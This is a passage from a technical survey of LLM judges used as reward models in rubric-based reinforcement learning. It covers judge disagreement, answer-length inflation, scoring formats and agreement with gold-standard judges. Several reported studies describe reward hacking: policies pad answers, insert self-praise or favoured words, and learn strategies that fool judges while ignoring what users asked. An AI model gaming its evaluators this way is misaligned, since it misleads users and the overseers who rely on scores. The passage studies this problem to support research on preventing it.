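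The filter that drops disagreements compares raw ratings, so it can drop rollouts just because one judge is stricter than the other. In additional runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter dropped 25% of 25,600 rollouts, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those. Much of this disagreement was probably a difference in strictness, which GRPO would have removed anyway. If one judge were exactly 1.3 points harsher on every rollout, the two would rank all rollouts identically, yet the filter would drop every one. Subtracting each judge's group average before comparing ratings would avoid this.

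Some of the dropped rollouts did show serious errors. One rubric required the answer to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. An answer that argued the opposite received 4.99 out of 5 from GPT-4o-mini and 1.96 from DeepSeek. Confidence weights would not have helped, since an expected rating of 4.99 is possible only if the judge assigns almost all its probability to a rating of 5.

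### Longer answers

Training also made answers much longer. The table shows results on the subset of 1,000 task prompts, with answers limited to 1,024 tokens, beside scores from the main test, which allowed 8,192.

| Training judge | Average characters | At least 4,000 characters | Score, short limit | Score, long limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 1,610 | 4% | 0.266 | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16% | 0.310 | 0.296 |
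| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 43% | 0.296 | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76% | 0.317 | 0.338 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 | 97% | 0.208 | 0.322 |

With the short limit, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge scored below the untrained model, because the limit cut off most of its answers. With the long limit, it scored higher than the policy trained with Gemini as judge. So how good a training judge appears can depend on a setting in the final test.

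The extra length was not necessary for a good score. Adding a length penalty to the reward from GPT-4o-mini cut the average answer to 1,815 characters and raised the score under the short limit from 0.296 to 0.314. Using LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, cut the average to 1,629 characters with almost no change in the score.

### Verdicts, ratings and critiques

Developers can also keep the judge and change the format of its answers. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Training separately for medicine and science gave eight settings, and testing each policy on two datasets gave 16 comparisons per change of format. GPT-OSS-120B graded the finished policies. The researchers measured the accuracy of the judges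 by comparing their verdicts on fixed rollouts with the consensus of three stronger models.

In the standard format, the judge considers one criterion per call, writes a short critique, and then gives a yes-or-no verdict. The table shows how often each change to this format improved the judge and the policy.

| Change | Judge more accurate | Fewer tied rewards | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rating from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 16 |
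| The verdict before the critique | At least 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 12 of 16 |
| All criteria in one call | At most 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 16 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of ratings to finer distinctions between rollouts. With yes-no verdicts, 26% to 38% of pairs in a group had tied rewards, and ratings reduced this share in every setting. But the advantage is modest, with an average gain of 0.007 over all 16 comparisons, and a fair coin would produce at least 10 heads in 16 tosses 23% of the time.

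Accuracy does not explain the pattern either. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings, yet the policy trained on ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. With Qwen2.5-3B, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings, but the policy trained on them did better in only three of eight comparisons.

In seven of the eight settings, five repeated calls agreed with each other more closely when the judge gave ratings than when it gave verdicts. Part of this difference comes from the agreement measure, which counts a 7 and an 8 as 90% agreement but "met" and "not met" as none. A judge that gives 7 and 8 equally often would score 0.95, while one that gives the same verdict nine times out of ten would score 0.82.

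Putting the verdict first helped most with the smaller judge, possibly because a weak model's mistaken critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. Leaving out the critique gave the most repeatable verdicts of the three formats but produced the best policy in only 3 of the 16 comparisons.

The share of ties did not reliably predict test scores. In runs on medical questions with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, leaving out the critique raised the share of tied pairs from 35% to 69% and the share of groups in which every response tied from 6% to 39%. Those groups gave the policy no training signal, yet its test scores barely changed, from 0.261 to 0.262 on HealthBench and from 0.321 to 0.323 on the other medical test.

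Judging all criteria in one call made the judge less accurate and less repeatable in most settings, and the policies trained this way were usually worse too. The smaller judge also credited more criteria, especially those near the beginning and middle of the rubric.

### Agreement with a reference judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a judge's test results can mislead. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as a gold-standard judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. They then used the smaller judges to train three policies of four to eight billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Finally, the gold-standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new task prompts.

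Some of the small judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned before scoring. Most of the reasoning judges had learned from examples of the gold judge's reasoning. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha on 738 fixed answers.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies, according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
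| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning without the gold judge's examples | 0.860 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 0.859 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 0.893 | High scores |

The judge with the highest agreement trained policies that failed, while one of the judges with the lowest agreement trained policies that scored well. The third and fourth judges had nearly the same agreement but opposite outcomes. Rubrics raised the agreement of the 14B judge but didn't prevent reward hacking, and larger judges without reasoning only delayed it.

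Agreement with the gold judge was more informative when comparing judges of the same kind. Yixin Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges on the gold judge's short, medium and long reasoning. Agreement rose with reasoning length, from 0.799 to 0.860 to 0.893, and the gold judge's scores for the policies generally rose too.

But the policies got those high scores by exploiting the gold judge. The researchers read more than 100 answers by one of the highest-scoring policies and found that it had learned a strategy that the gold judge rated highly even though the answers did not do what the user had asked. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The gold judge and the training judges shared this weakness, so a comparison between them counts it as agreement, much as a reliability study counts a shared bias as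 signal.

The timing may also explain why agreement was a poor guide. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, probably because the policies had found the strategy. The 738 answers came from the same collection as the judges' training data, and none came from the policies late in training, so a test on them could not measure how a judge would score answers that used the strategy.

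### Biases that training amplifies

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The experiments vary only the bias. One judge scores each answer with the rubric, which gives the clean score. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds a chosen feature in the answer. Using two judges lets the researchers track the clean score and the bonus separately while the policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on their sum.

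They tried four features, each on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench. Reward hacking occurred in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means successful answers were more likely than unsuccessful ones to have the feature.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
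| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | A certain tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained policy scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on HealthBench, so four of the six biases left the policy worse than before training. The policy learned features earlier if they already correlated with good answers, probably because training for quality also made them more common. It learned self-praise last, but self-praise did the most damage. The order was similar with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

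These results show why a single G-study before training could miss a serious bias. If a share f of rollouts has the feature, a bonus of 0.5 contributes a variance of 0.25 × f × (1 − f). When 1% of rollouts have the feature, this variance is about 0.0025, far below the 0.040 for true quality in the invented example. When half of them have it, the variance is 0.0625, more than that for true quality. When all of them have it, the variance is zero, and the rewards look normal even though the policy has changed.

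Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges with the errors they naturally make. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions in runs that differed only in the judge. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with that majority on 92% of each.

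Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% without rising. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench and later lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

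This is good evidence that a judge's accuracy matters, at least when the difference is large and training is long. It seems to conflict with *Judging the Judges*, in which training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge produced a better policy than training with GPT-OSS-120B. But those runs used at most 800 task prompts, while Mahmoud and colleagues trained for five passes over about 12,500 medical prompts. The shorter runs may have ended before the policy learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's errors. The two studies also used different scoring formats, and GPT-4o-mini was the final grader in one of them.

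Even the more accurate judge could not make up for gaps in the rubrics. Frontier models preferred the trained policy when grading with the rubric, but the untrained one when comparing the answers without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### Whether reliability predicts training success

None of these studies estimated Eρ² within groups for several judges and then trained a policy with each. The closest measure is agreement between repeated calls, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments the format with the highest agreement rarely trained the best policy. So nobody has yet shown that a judge's measured reliability predicts how well it will train a policy.

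The evidence that a more accurate judge helps is stronger, but still mixed. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compares 12 combinations of policy and judge on a task with checkable answers. Policies exploited a judge less if it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14). But training with these judges did not detectably improve the policies' accuracy on new questions.

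Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a more accurate judge also trained a better policy. They trained a simple classifier to read verdicts from the internal activity of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, instead of asking the model for them. On science criteria, the classifier matched GPT-4o's verdicts much better (F1 of 0.835) than an ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge did (0.609). The policy trained with the classifier scored 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the one trained with the larger judge. However, the classifier returned probabilities while the larger judge returned yes-no verdicts, so fewer ties could also have contributed to the higher policy score.

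In *QUBRIC*, by contrast, policies trained with three judges of very different sizes were similar in quality. The largest open-weight judge produced fewer groups in which all rollouts passed or all failed, and a Claude Sonnet judge favoured longer answers, but neither difference had much effect on the final scores.

The choice of final grader complicates most of these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues graded their policies with GPT-OSS-120B, which could favour policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. The regraded scores in *Judging the Judges* show that changing the grader can reverse a ranking.

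A second grader does not always show whether a training gain is real. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 321 instruction-following prompts with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On 81 other prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039. When GPT-5.4-mini graded the policies before and after training, the gain was 0.023, which could easily be chance (p = 0.243). Some of the first gain probably comes from selection, because the researchers picked the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts. They also generated new answers for the second grader, so the smaller gain could be due to the grader, the new answers, or both.

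A cleaner experiment would change only the judge's reliability. Researchers could train on verdicts averaged over one, three or nine calls to the same judge. Averaging would reduce the chance variation between calls but no other noise. It would also produce fewer ties, so the researchers would need to round the averages or report the effect of ties separately. A second set of runs could replace the repeated calls with calls to different judges of similar accuracy, to test whether reducing stable disagreement helps more.

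Such a study would need more training runs than most of these studies had. In the comparison of verdicts and ratings, the typical standard deviation between repeated runs was about 0.006. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of 0.01 four times out of five would take about six runs per condition. If runs vary as much as the thresholds in *Judging the Judges* suggest, detecting the same difference would take many more.
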